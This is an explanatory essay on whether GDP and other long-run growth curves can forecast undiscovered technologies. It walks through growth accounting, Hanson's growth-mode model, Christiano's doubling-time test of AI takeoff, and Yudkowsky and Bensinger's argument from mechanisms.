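# Can GDP and Other Growth Curves Reveal New Technologies Before Their Mechanisms Are Discovered?

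## What GDP measures and what one might hope to learn from it

A growth curve records how a quantity, such as a country's output, the speed of its computers or the price of an hour of light, has changed over time. Forecasters sometimes extend these curves to judge when new technologies will arrive and how much difference they will make. Since 2008 a small group of economists and AI researchers has argued over whether this works for artificial intelligence. Some think that the long record of economic growth limits what anyone should expect from AI. Others think that such a record contains almost no information about undiscovered mechanisms (the physical, biological or computational processes by which technologies produce their effects), and that forecasters have to reason from the technology itself. They argue most about the record of gross domestic product, or GDP.

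### GDP, world output and doubling times

GDP is the market value of all final goods and services that a country produces in a year. Counting only final goods and services prevents double counting. In an example from PNNL, a US national laboratory, GDP includes a coat but not the fabric, buttons and zip that went into it, since the coat's price already covers them. Economists usually calculate GDP by adding up spending by households, government and foreign buyers of exports, plus business investment, and then subtracting spending on imports. The St. Louis Fed's *What Is GDP, and Why Is It Important?* (2019, since updated) puts US GDP at about $31 trillion at the end of 2025. That total leaves out second-hand sales, purchases of shares, volunteering and parents' care of their own children.

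Price changes complicate comparisons of GDP between years. If GDP rises 10%, from $20 trillion to $22 trillion, while prices rise 6%, the economy has produced only about 3.8% more. Statisticians call the price-adjusted figure real GDP. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US figures, the growth rates in the news are nearly always changes in real GDP.

World output is GDP for the whole world. To add rupees to dollars, statisticians convert both into "international dollars", a hypothetical currency that buys the same amount everywhere. The series in Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* covers the years 1 to 2025 and combines three sources. It uses World Bank figures from 1990 onwards, extends the 1990 level back to 1820 with growth rates from the Maddison Project, and goes further back with older estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison.

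The early part of that series is much less reliable than the late part. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a background paper to the book *What We Owe the Future*, found only two estimates of long-run world output that came close to best practice: Maddison's, and one by the economist Brad DeLong that goes back to one million BC. Both draw heavily on population estimates. The reason, DeLong explains in a piece for Equitable Growth, is that for about 95% of the time since the invention of agriculture, better technology led to more people at a roughly constant standard of living. Anyone who accepts this can estimate ancient output by multiplying population by a roughly fixed income per person. The ancient part of the output curve is therefore largely a population curve in other units, and a forecaster who fits a line through it is partly fitting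 the assumption that income stayed roughly constant.

A steady growth rate implies a fixed doubling time:

doubling time in years = ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + growth rate)

An economy growing at 2.8% a year doubles in about 25 years, one growing at 19% doubles in 4, and one growing at 100% doubles in 1. Over twenty years, the first becomes about 1.7 times as large, the second 32 times, and the third a million times. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander about the AI debate, uses 25 years as a round figure for the doubling time of today's world economy. Recent growth has been a little faster. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) puts it at 3.5% for 2025 and forecasts 3.1% for 2026, according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). Those rates correspond to doubling times of 20 and 23 years.

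The IMF's forecast is also an example of an aggregate curve, a time series that sums or averages over many activities rather than tracking the performance of a single technology. The 3.1% figure covers growth of 2.1% in the advanced economies, 3.7% in developing and emerging ones, and a contraction in the Middle East and Central Asia. IMF economists think the boom in AI spending is offsetting the damage from an oil price that they expect to rise by nearly 41% this year. Somebody who had only the world total would see a slightly dull year and could not tell that an oil shock and an investment boom had been pushing growth in opposite directions.

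Even economists who know about the shocks find GDP hard to predict. Michael McCracken, of the St. Louis Fed, thinks a forecaster is doing well to predict growth more accurately than the historical average does two or perhaps three quarters ahead. This is less of a problem for long-run forecasters, because they extend the average, while McCracken is talking about fluctuations around it.

### Growth accounting and the residual

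An economy can produce more because it has more machines and buildings, because people work more hours, or because it gets more out of the same machines and hours. Economists would like to know how much growth comes from each. They can roughly measure capital and labour, but nobody has a direct measure of how well an economy uses them. So they measure it "through the back door", as Reed College's teaching note *Case of the Day* puts it, by subtracting the growth that capital and labour account for from total growth.

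The usual starting point is a production function, a formula that links output Y to capital K, labour L and a term A for everything else:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Here α is capital's share of national income, the part that goes to owners of capital as opposed to workers. When quantities multiply, their growth rates (if small) add, and raising a quantity to the power α multiplies its growth rate by α. The formula therefore turns into a sum:

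output growth = capital share × capital growth + labour share × labour growth + total factor productivity growth

Total factor productivity is A, and its growth is the output growth left after subtracting the contributions of capital and labour. Suppose output grows by 3% in a year, capital by 4% and labour by 1%, and capital's share is 0.35. Capital then contributes 0.35 × 4% = 1.40%, and labour contributes 0.65 × 1% = 0.65%, for a total of 2.05%. The remaining 0.95% is total factor productivity growth.

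The 0.95% is calculated as a remainder, so any error in the other figures ends up in it. If the statisticians had missed some investment and capital had really grown by 5%, the remainder would be 0.60%. The same remainder can also have different causes. One country might get its 0.95% from electric motors and another from farm workers moving to factory jobs where they produce more. Economists often call this remainder the Solow residual, after Robert Solow. N. Gregory Mankiw's textbook, published by Macmillan, gives better knowledge of production methods as its most common source, but notes that total factor productivity can change for many reasons.

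Abramovitz (1956), in *Resource and Output Trends in the United States Since 1870*, measured the remainder by comparing the decade 1869–78 with the decade 1944–53. Net national product per head (output minus wear and tear on capital, divided by population) had roughly quadrupled, while hours of work per head had fallen slightly and capital per head had about tripled. He combined the two inputs into one index, weighting labour and capital by what each earned in the 1920s, and found that total input per head had risen by only about 14%. Output per unit of input must then have risen by about 250%, so nearly all of the increase in American output per head came from the remainder. When he repeated the calculation with weights from the 1870s, inputs per head rose by 44% and productivity still rose by 175%.

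He thought students of growth should find this sobering. Since they knew little about why productivity rises, its huge share in the result was "some sort of measure of our ignorance" about the causes of growth. He thought some of the apparent rise in productivity was really a rise in uncounted inputs, because the standard figures treated an hour of work by a trained engineer like any other hour and left spending on education, health and research out of the capital stock. A larger market might also have made production more efficient by allowing more specialisation. He still expected a large unexplained part to remain after all such allowances.

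A year later, Solow gave the same remainder a more confident label, "technical change". But according to *Why Was Rate and Direction So Important?*, a later history of this research, he explicitly used the term as shorthand for any kind of shift in the production function. So "technical change" in such a table does not necessarily mean inventions.

Abramovitz also found that American productivity had grown at a fairly constant rate since the 1880s. He considered this perhaps the most significant fact in the country's record since the Civil War, but left open whether it would continue. Trend extrapolation forecasts by continuing a fitted curve without a model of what produces it, so it relies on this kind of regularity. Seventy years of steady growth are some evidence that the next ten will be similar, but a forecaster who doesn't know why growth was steady also doesn't know what would change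 it.

### Three questions about an undiscovered technology

People who ask whether growth curves can reveal a new technology may mean quite different things, and the example of nuclear weapons helps distinguish them. Suppose a clever person in 1800 had Maddison's figures for average world income, which HumanProgress gives in 2011 dollars as about $800 per person in the year 1 and about $1,140 in 1800. That is growth of about 0.02% a year. What could this person hope to learn from these figures about the atomic bomb?

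(a) What is the mechanism? In this case, a neutron can split a uranium nucleus, releasing more neutrons that can split more nuclei in a chain reaction. Chemists had identified uranium by 1800, but nobody knew then that atoms had nuclei. Nobody could have worked out the mechanism from income figures, just as nobody can infer the electric motor from a residual of 0.95%, because too many different causes would produce the same numbers.

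(b) Will something new arrive, and when? Our observer might ask whether people will ever have a weapon that destroys a city in one explosion, and whether to expect it by 1850, by 1950 or not before 2300. This requires no knowledge of neutrons. A vague answer, such as "something far more destructive than gunpowder, probably within two or three centuries", could be correct and useful. Knowing the mechanism doesn't settle the date either. Physicists have understood for decades how fusion powers the sun, but they still disagree about when it will supply electricity to a city.

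(c) How large and how sudden will the effect be? Someone could predict the right century for the new kind of bomb and still be badly wrong about this. The first one might be a few per cent better than the best of the old kind, or a thousand times better. Armies might adopt it gradually, or the world might change overnight.

Hardly anyone in the debate claims that GDP can reveal a technology's mechanism. The dispute is over whether it can help predict when new technologies will arrive, how large their effects will be, and how sudden. An argument that settles one of these questions can seem to settle the others. For example, a critic might show that nobody in 1800 could have worked out nuclear fission from economic data. A defender of extrapolation can accept this, and the critic still has to show that the data were equally useless for guessing the date or scale of what was coming. Defenders,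 in turn, can cite a smooth curve of output through the Industrial Revolution as evidence about how suddenly new technology changes the economy as a whole, but not about how suddenly any one machine changed what people could do.

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated AI takeoff on a blog in 2008. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, extended some of Hanson's case in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* and debated Yudkowsky in late 2021, in exchanges that Astral Codex Ten later summarised. The debates were mainly about how long takeoff, the period in which AI goes from a modest to an overwhelming effect on the world, would last. Much of the discussion concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do the range of intellectual work that humans do. Christiano stated his forecast entirely in doubling times: world output will double over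 some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. One can test this claim about how sudden takeoff will be without knowing how the AI works.

### Outside view and inside view

The dispute reflects a more general disagreement about how to forecast. Suppose a city wants to know how long a new tram line will take to build. Its engineers can list the tasks, estimate how long each will take and add up the estimates. This is the inside view, which works from the details of the case. Or someone can look up how long other cities took to build their tram lines and predict something similar. This is the outside view, which sets most of those details aside and relies on the record of similar cases. The set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar is the reference class.

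Extrapolating a GDP curve is an outside-view forecast, with past years or past economic transformations as the reference class. An inside-view forecast instead uses a technical model, which is an argument based on how the technology works.

The outside view is attractive because it relies on how long other tram lines actually took, not on how long their engineers hoped they would take. Its weakness is the choice of reference class. Astral Codex Ten describes how debates about AI slide into "reference class tennis", in which each side answers the other's analogy with a new one. One side says AI will be slow because it is an economic transition like the Industrial Revolution, and the other says it will be sudden because it is an invention like the nuclear bomb. With so many possible comparisons, either side can get almost any answer.

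Forecasters who take the outside view using only economic data must still choose a reference class, and they can reach different conclusions even from the same dataset. One who uses the last few decades will expect world output to keep growing by a few per cent a year. Another who uses the last two thousand years will see that growth was close to zero for most of that period and then rose to its present rate, and may conclude that another large rise would not be unusual.

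## The case for extrapolating long-run trends

Robin Hanson concluded from the whole record of world output that growth will probably speed up enormously again, perhaps within a century. Paul Christiano relies less on any particular curve. He thinks that technologies usually improve gradually, and that the world economy will therefore accelerate for several years before AI transforms it completely. Hanson extrapolates the pattern of past accelerations and Christiano the usual pace at which inventions improve, so neither expects growth to stay at about 3% a year forever.

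### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), Hanson tried to describe two million years of economic history with a few constant growth rates. He revised the paper until December 2000, and the figures below come from the May 2000 version. According to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation that later published its own model of the same history, he was the first to study economic output, rather than population, over such a long period.

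He started from Brad DeLong's population-based estimates of world output and replaced the oldest figures with newer estimates of about ten thousand people around 2 million BC and about half a million around 750,000 BC. This gave him 54 data points.

Hanson calls a long period in which output grows at a roughly constant rate a growth mode. His first model simply adds several modes together:

world output at time t = c₁ × 2^(t/T₁) + c₂ × 2^(t/T₂) + …

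Each T is the doubling time of one mode, and each c sets that mode's size at time zero. A mode with a short doubling time can start as a negligible part of the total and still overtake everything else. Hanson thinks farming did this. Farmers multiplied for several thousand years before they made up most of the world economy, and for most of that time total output grew barely faster than before.

Four modes fitted the data with an average error of 1.8%. The average error was 10% for the best hyperbolic curve, in which growth speeds up as the economy gets larger until output becomes infinite (in this case in 2004). One of the four modes had a doubling time of 58 years and dominated from 1730 to 1903, but Hanson couldn't match it to any real way of life. It seemed to be there only because the change from farming to industry was too gradual for a simple sum of modes to reproduce.

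He therefore tried a formula that allows both gradual and sudden transitions. If x is the output of the old economy and y the output of the new one, total output is

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

With a = 1 this is the plain sum. If a is very large, the total is almost equal to the larger of the two, so the growth rate switches abruptly when y overtakes x. If a is close to 0, the growth rate moves from the old value to the new one very slowly. Economists call this a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES, formula, and use it to describe how easily one thing can replace another. With it, Hanson needed only three economic modes:

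| Mode | Doubling time | Start of dominance | Speed-up over previous mode | Doublings of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains (size, not output) | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – | about 16 |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 times | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 145 times | more than 9.2 so far |

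This model has as many adjustable numbers as the four-mode sum, and its total squared error was 8.5% smaller. The best value of a was 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming, meaning a sharp transition, and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry, meaning a very gradual one. Hanson attributes the difference to hunters and farmers competing for the same land and labour, while farming and industry helped each other. Better farming freed workers for factories, and farmers could often use industrial inventions. He added brain size as a reference because an economy like ours could not begin until there was an animal with hands and a large enough brain.

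The industry row looks odd because the world economy in 2000 was doubling about every 15 years, not every 6.3, and few people would say that industry overtook farming only in 2020. Hal Finney, whom Hanson thanks in the paper, raised both points in a mailing-list message of March 2000. Hanson replies that the economy is still in the middle of a long transition, and that "industry" may be the wrong name for the new mode. He looked for things that were growing at the new rate before the whole economy was, and found some in science. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took about a century to double. He therefore tentatively suggested that the new mode consists of specialists exchanging knowledge through networks.

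### From the modes to a date and a speed

To forecast from the table, Hanson assumed that the next mode would resemble the earlier ones in how much faster it grows and how much growth comes before it.

The industrial doubling time is 6.3 years, or about 330 weeks. If the next mode speeds up growth by the same factor as one of the earlier modes did, its doubling time will be 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks.

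To estimate when the next mode would take over, he counted how many times each mode had doubled, at its own growth rate, while it dominated. Farming doubled about 7.6 times. If industry also doubles 7.6 times from 2020 onwards, at 6.3 years per doubling, that will take about 48 years, and the next mode will take over around 2067. Using hunting's 8.9 doublings gives 2075, and using the 16 doublings of brain size gives 2120. When he counted doublings of total world output instead, he got 1976 and 1996, both already past when he wrote, and 2072 when he included brain size.

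Hanson's forecasts have changed considerably with the model. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson (1998) expected a new mode within about 50 years, with a doubling time between one month and four years. In an essay from the same month, *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) used a model of the supply and demand for investment and got roughly a century and a half. In the abstract of the final paper, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (2000) claims only that history "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, with a doubling time measured in days. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints their 2008 blog exchange, in which Hanson gave a chance of between a quarter and a half that the series would *not* continue roughly as before.

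Hanson also tried to estimate how sudden the change would be. In his 2004 essay *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, which Finney (2004) reposted to a mailing list, he imagined a transition as gradual as the one from farming to industry, with growth of 6% a year in 2040. In 2041 the extra growth would be too small to distinguish from a normal fluctuation, but growth would then reach 8% in 2042, 14% in 2043, 50% in 2044, 150% in 2045 and 500% in 2046. Even a transition this gradual would go from barely noticeable to overwhelming in about five years.

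### Why Hanson names AI

Hanson uses the curve to estimate when something new will arrive and how large and sudden its effect will be. He doesn't claim that the curve shows its mechanism. In 2008 he described his history of growth as largely agnostic about the innovations behind it.

Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could predict a one-month doubling time without knowing what the next big innovation would be, such as an AI that redesigns itself or a series of drugs that each add five IQ points. Hanson answered that his estimate was unconditional. He agreed that different innovations would bring different growth rates, but he didn't know which would come next, so he used the past as a guide to the whole range of possibilities. A life insurer similarly estimates how long a new customer will live without knowing whether she smokes, although it has data on millions of people and Hanson had only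 three growth modes.

The essay that Finney reposted also shows that someone watching only for changes in the growth rate would have missed nearly every invention in the history of technology. Hanson lists language, fire, writing, cities, printing presses, steam engines and electricity among the hundreds of innovations that did not individually raise the long-run growth rate. In his account, they were part of how a mode grows.

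He argued from costs that the next growth mode could come from machines able to do almost everything people do. People spend only a small part of their budgets on land and energy, so even very cheap energy or plentiful land in space would not save them much. But about 70% of world income pays for human labour. Machines have mostly made workers more productive without replacing them, so slow growth in the number of workers has limited growth in output. If machines could replace workers in almost every job, factories could build new workers as fast as the economy needed them. Simple growth models then easily give economic doubling times of a month or less.

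Hanson thought that at the existing rate of progress programmers might take centuries to write such software, and that scanning human brains and simulating them on computers would probably work within about half a century. He based these views on wage data and on judgements about software and brain scanning, not on the output curve, so he uses a technical model too when he considers the mechanism.

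Finney noticed a conflict with another of Hanson's essays. It concluded that the world economy takes a long time to absorb even very widely useful technologies like the computer, so a single new technology is unlikely to push the economy quickly into very fast growth. One possible answer is that ordinary computers still need people to work with them, while machines that replace nearly all workers would not. But that answer depends entirely on what the technology can do, which the growth curve doesn't show.

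### Testing abstractions on known cases

In 2008, Hanson argued that the history of farming and factories can be a guide to AI because of how abstractions work. An abstraction is a description that keeps some details of a thing and ignores the rest, and which details matter depends on the question. Someone working out how hard a hammer hits needs its length and the weight of its head but not its colour, while colour matters more than weight to someone deciding whether it would look good on a wall. So even if AI is very different from farming, the two might still be alike in the respects that determine economic growth.

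New abstractions are easy to invent, so Hanson thinks people should test them where there is plenty of data before applying them to something nobody has seen. For example, he says that before believing a theory of how Newton and Einstein reached their great insights, people should check whether it also explains more ordinary ones, since there are so few people like Newton. He argued that his own concepts came from the study of economic growth, where hundreds of researchers had spent decades comparing them with data, and that Yudkowsky's concepts, such as "optimization power", had not been tested in a similar way.

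Yudkowsky asked whether an observer following this rule before humans existed could have predicted what human intelligence would do, using only abstractions already tested on earlier animals. Hanson conceded that some such observers might not have had enough evidence to do a decent job. This matters because Yudkowsky thinks AI is a change of the same kind as the arrival of human intelligence. A forecaster who uses only tested concepts will avoid many bad theories, but will also be unprepared for an event that requires a new concept.

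Yudkowsky also pointed out that data can fit an abstract model without giving much reason to believe it. Some growth economists assume that people produce new ideas by combining old ones. If each new idea combines three old ones, 100 ideas allow 161,700 combinations, far more than anyone can try. He argued that the rest of such a model relies only on the assumption that there are more ideas than people to explore them. If the model fits the growth record, that is some evidence for this assumption, but not for the claim that ideas come from combining other ideas in threes.

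Another problem with Hanson's defence is that his forecast depends on an idea economists had not tested, that speed-ups between growth modes tend to be of similar size. They had tested many ideas about growth within the industrial period, but by his own account, nobody had formally modelled history as a sequence of exponential modes before he did. In 2008 he also listed, among the things he and Yudkowsky seemed to agree on, that long-term trends are only weakly suggestive of future events.

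### How much three modes can support

Three modes give only two economic speed-ups, of about 250 and 145 times, and two numbers can easily be similar by accident. If we treat the logarithms of the speed-ups as draws from a normal distribution, the standard 95% prediction interval for the next one runs from no speed-up at all to about 39,000 times. That would mean a doubling time between seven years and an hour and a half. Adding the speed-up from brains to hunting narrows the range of doubling times to between three and a half days and seven weeks. Nearly all the apparent precision therefore depends on treating the growth of animal brains as the same sort of thing as the growth of an economy. Hanson warns that the two aren't directly comparable.

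The speed-ups also depend on which curve Hanson fits. The four-mode sum gives a next doubling time of 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years, and dates of 1963, 2032, 2066 or 2162. He prefers the CES version, which gives a much narrower range but fits the data only slightly better. That version also puts the industrial doubling time at 6.3 years, a rate the world economy has never reached. At the 15-year doubling time he could observe, industry grew only about 60 times faster than farming. Another 60-fold speed-up would cut the doubling time to three months, which would still be astonishing but is much longer than two weeks.

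The same data can also be read without any modes. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* uses a version of DeLong's series and finds that growth has risen roughly in line with the size of the economy. On that reading, there were no long plateaus between jumps, and there is no reason to count doublings to estimate when the next jump is due.

Hanson tested his models on the past using only data up to 1900. The four-mode sum predicted that world output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it grew 37-fold. The CES version predicted only 22-fold, because it put the takeover by industry in 2060 instead of 2020. He concluded that the method is less reliable for dates than for growth rates. This is a fair test of how well the curves extrapolate a transition that has already begun. But industry was already well under way in 1900, so the test can't show whether anyone could have foreseen its rise.

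For a harder test, suppose somebody in 1700 had known the table's doubling times for brains, hunting and farming, and had used Hanson's method to predict what would come next. She would have divided farming's doubling time of 909 years by the earlier speedups of about 150 and 250, and expected a new doubling time of four to six years. That is close to Hanson's fitted 6.3 years and passably close to the 15 to 25 years actually observed. She would have predicted industry for about AD 3200 if she assumed that farming would double 8.9 times, as hunting did, or for AD 9700 if she used the 16 doublings of brain size. She would have been roughly right about how much faster growth would become, but wrong by more than a thousand years about when. The same proportional error would matter much less today, since a few extra doublings of 6 or 15 years take decades rather than millennia.

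Hanson's model can also be tested against a quarter-century of new data. The CES version implies that growth in 2020 should be halfway between the farming and industry rates, or about 5.7% a year. It also implies that world output should have grown by a factor of about 2.7 between 2000 and 2019, while the four-mode sum implies about 2.4. According to Open Philanthropy, output only doubled. The comparison is a little unfair to Hanson, because DeLong's preferred series includes an allowance for newer and more varied goods that ordinary GDP figures mostly leave out. Still, growth so far shows no sign of approaching the 6.3-year doubling time on which his forecast of a two-week doubling time rests.

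Hanson has also looked for support in archaeology. His blog post *Testing My Growth Model* argues that if hunting was one long mode, there should have been no separate revolution in human behaviour around 50,000 years ago. He cites finds such as stone-tipped spears from South Africa about 200,000 years older than archaeologists had expected, and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan that already had many features of farming villages. These finds count against a sudden revolution, but they fit a steadily accelerating curve just as well as a sequence of modes. The post also treats the change to farming as about as smooth as the change to industry, while in the paper it was much sharper. One commenter objected that a new mode "within a century or so" wasn't much of a prediction, because most readers would not live long enough to check it.

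### Christiano's four-year doubling

Christiano forecasts that world output will double over a full four years before it first doubles in one. This forecast is easier to check and doesn't depend on how many growth modes there have been. He also expects an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. He calls this pattern "slow takeoff" only in comparison with Yudkowsky's view. Christiano expects weaker AI to be economically important before powerful AI exists, so AI changes the world *sooner* in his slow takeoff than in a fast one.

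He chose the thresholds so that a failure would have no plausible precedent in the growth record. In 2021 he put the chance of failure at about 30%.

Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for AI Impacts, checked the claim about precedents by asking whether output had ever doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. In one near miss, world output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 but had not doubled in the 1,200 years before. The case doesn't technically count because output had doubled within the 1,200 years that ended in 1200. Output also fell between 1100 and 1300, so part of the later growth was probably recovery. Kokotajlo has separately questioned GDP as a measure of takeoff in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*.

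In Hanson's imagined transition of the 2040s, output grows by 6.5%, 8%, 14% and 50% in the four years from 2041 to 2044, which makes it 1.97 times as large. In 2045 it more than doubles, growing by 150%. The economy would therefore just miss a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling, which would make this a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition. Hanson modelled this transition on the Industrial Revolution, the more gradual of the two economic transitions in his table, and it falls almost exactly on the line between the two sides of the later debate.

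### Why progress might usually be smooth

Christiano argues mainly that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, and usually almost as useful. So before there is an AI that could make the economy grow by 100% a year, there should be a weaker one that could make it grow by perhaps 50%. He expects the gap between the two to be years, not months. He thinks the historical record supports this kind of argument very well, with nuclear weapons as the largest exception.

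Investment should make progress even smoother. If AI systems are already worth billions and an inexpensive technique could make them ten times as valuable, many companies will be looking for it. Somebody will probably find at least part of it long before it could produce one enormous jump. Large jumps are more likely in a neglected field, where nobody has made the easy improvements. This argument works only if investors can see the reward in advance and know roughly where to look. Investment in better candles, for example, would not have led to the light bulb much sooner.

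People also tend to improve what they measure and care about. If customers pay for faster chips, engineers will work on speed every year, and speed will rise fairly steadily. A sudden jump is more likely in a quality that nobody was trying to improve and that changed as a side effect. GDP adds up what people pay for, so by this argument it should be among the less jumpy measures.

Carl Shulman, who also contributed to the 2008 debate, adds that single breakthroughs average out when very many people contribute to a field. If n people make independent contributions of similar average size, the total grows in proportion to n, while its random variation grows only in proportion to √n. Relative to the total, the variation with 100 contributors is a tenth of what it would be with one, and with 10,000 it is a hundredth.

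In 2008, Hanson gave the example of Douglas Engelbart, who understood by 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed, though it should have pulled far ahead of everyone else if a few big insights were enough. Hanson argues that most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

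The averaging works only if no single contribution is enormous compared with all the others and the contributions are roughly independent. If ten thousand engineers all use the same new method, its effect will not average out. Averaging both helps and hinders anyone trying to spot new technologies in GDP, because it makes the total predictable but hides most individual inventions in it.

### Does a precursor have a proportionate effect?

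Yudkowsky accepts that weaker AI will come before stronger AI, but he objects to inferring that the weaker version's effect will be nearly as large. A nuclear chain reaction shows how this inference can fail. In a uranium pile where each neutron leads on average to 0.9994 new ones, the reaction dies out, while in a pile where the average is 1.0006, it grows. These averages differ by only about 0.1%, but after 10,000 generations the first pile has almost no neutrons left for each one it started with, and the second has about 400. A physicist would therefore measure a large jump in heat between the two piles even though the number of new neutrons per neutron had increased smoothly.

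He thinks that intelligence may have a similar threshold. Human brains are only three or four times as large as chimpanzee brains and have much the same architecture, but humans have built cities and gone to the moon, and chimpanzees have done neither. An AI slightly too weak to keep improving itself might rewrite its own code to run, say, 50% faster and then find nothing else to improve. Such an AI would not have given the economy several years of rapid growth.

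Christiano regards the comparison with chimpanzees as the best argument against his view, but a weak one. Evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not for ability in science or economic production, and human technology was close to a side effect. Engineers will be trying to make their AI systems useful at every stage, so an AI at the level of a chimpanzee would be nothing like a chimpanzee. Christiano thinks it would probably be valuable enough to give its owner a decisive advantage in the world of 2018. He also expects a weaker AI to improve itself, though more slowly, and expects AI to pass any threshold of general ability well before it is powerful enough to transform the economy.

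He accepts that nuclear weapons were a real jump, but says there were strong, specific reasons to expect one. He would be fairly persuaded by equally strong reasons to expect a jump in AI. This is a sensible answer to the mere possibility of a threshold, but it means the trend argument can't settle the matter alone. To know whether AI is an exception, one has to look at how it works, as physicists had to look at how neutrons behave.

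The part about engineers seems stronger to me than the part about thresholds.

Customers will pay for a weaker AI if it does useful work, and companies will improve it for them. But if some important ability of AI appears only above a threshold, customers will not reward companies for getting close to it, just as nobody can sell a pile of uranium that is slightly too small to sustain a reaction.

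Even steady progress might not show up in GDP early enough. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* considers AI that can replace human workers completely, so that total output is human output plus AI output. AI output can then grow very quickly for years while it is still too small to affect the total. Its growth rate determines whether Christiano is right that total output will double over four years before it first doubles over one. Suppose human output stays at H and AI output multiplies by g every year, where g is more than 2. The first one-year doubling of total output starts when AI output reaches H/(g − 2). If g is 2.5, AI output is by then twice human output and the economy has almost tripled in the previous four years, so Christiano is right. If g is 3, the economy has almost exactly doubled. If g is 5, it has grown by only a third, and Christiano is wrong, even though AI output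 grew at a constant rate throughout.

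## The case for reasoning from the technology itself

Christiano accepts that nuclear weapons were an exception to gradual progress and that there were specific physical reasons to expect one. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks forecasters should start with such reasons, and he gives long-run trends very little weight. Rob Bensinger, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defended the same view in the 2021 discussions. They argue that the history of economic growth, or of technology in general, is nearly irrelevant to what an undiscovered machine will be able to do.

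### The independence argument

Bensinger compares two universes. In one of them there is an algorithm, unlike present methods but within researchers' reach, that can do science about as well as a person without enormous amounts of computing. In the other there is no such algorithm. He sees no reason to expect that ships, bridges, explosives or world output would have grown more abruptly in the first universe than in the second. His argument has three premises:

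1. Whether a mechanism exists, and how strong it is, is a fact of physics or computer science.
2. Until somebody finds the mechanism, ship sizes and GDP would look the same whether or not it exists.
3. An observation that is equally likely whether or not a claim is true gives no reason to become more or less confident in the claim.

It follows that ship sizes and GDP are at best very weak evidence about the mechanism. The last premise is a consequence of Bayes' rule:

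odds after seeing the data = odds before × (probability of the data if the mechanism exists ÷ probability of the data if it doesn't)

If the data are equally likely whether or not the mechanism exists, they should not change the estimated probability that it exists. If the data are 10% more likely when the mechanism exists, someone who started at 20% should move to about 22%.

Yudkowsky had already asked Hanson what an observer before humans existed could have predicted. He now imagined such observers recording how high different species fly and calculating how surprising it would be for one species to leave the atmosphere. Even with excellent data, they would have no idea that a descendant of some nearby apes would walk on the moon.

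The argument works better for the strength of a mechanism than for the date of its discovery. Uranium nuclei could split in the Middle Ages just as they could in 1945, but no medieval kingdom could have paid for the Manhattan Project's factories, even if it had known the physics. The size of the economy affects how many people search for a mechanism and how much they can spend. So GDP might help predict when a mechanism will be discovered, even if it has no bearing on what there is to find.

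### A bomb foretold in 1800

Bensinger's main example is about strength. Suppose that in 1800 a reliable alien announces that totally new physics will one day let people build bombs that could destroy at least a city. How likely is such a bomb to ignite the atmosphere or destroy the Earth in some other way?

Bensinger thinks someone with good records of boats and buildings would be plainly mistaken to conclude from their gradual growth that such an extreme bomb was very unlikely. If the bomb works by a different mechanism from gunpowder, its power depends on that mechanism, and the history of boats is negligible evidence about it. He doesn't think people in 1800 should have expected the end of the world. They might have found a valid reason to suspect that the Earth would survive, but he thinks they couldn't have been confident of it.

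Physicists on the Manhattan Project asked whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the nitrogen in the air. They compared the energy fusing nitrogen nuclei would release with the energy the hot gas would lose as radiation, and found that the reaction would die out. They did not use the sizes of earlier explosions in the calculation.

Bensinger also considers whether a lone inventor could build the bomb in a basement. He thinks this sounds absurd almost entirely because a city-destroying weapon sounds absurd, and only slightly because the inventor works alone in a basement. The real bomb needed rare materials, many scientists and huge factories because of how nuclear fission works. If the physics had been different, one stubborn scientist might have been able to build it.

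A reader of the discussion thought that people in 1800 could have done better than this. Meteors strike the Earth and volcanoes erupt without starting a reaction that consumes the planet, and minerals occur in the ground in many concentrations without exploding. A city-destroying bomb would therefore probably need materials or conditions that nobody had tried, and these would probably be expensive. Another reader objected that a world in which every nuclear explosion set fire to its surroundings would have looked exactly the same in 1800. Both readers reasoned from physical facts, though, as Bensinger recommends.

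The example favors Bensinger's argument more than a real forecasting problem would, because the alien has announced that a new mechanism is coming and given a lower limit for its power. Old trends may well be useless to somebody who knows that much. Most forecasters don't, and they have to estimate how likely such a mechanism is to appear at all.

### Shah's 5% and the skeleton in Alice's house

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, proposed starting from the historical record. If, hypothetically, 1 in 20 past technologies had produced a sudden, enormous effect, someone in 1800 should start by giving an Earth-destroying bomb about a 5% chance, then revise that estimate as technical details come in. He agreed that "totally new physics" is an important detail and makes past cases harder to use, but he wouldn't discard them entirely.

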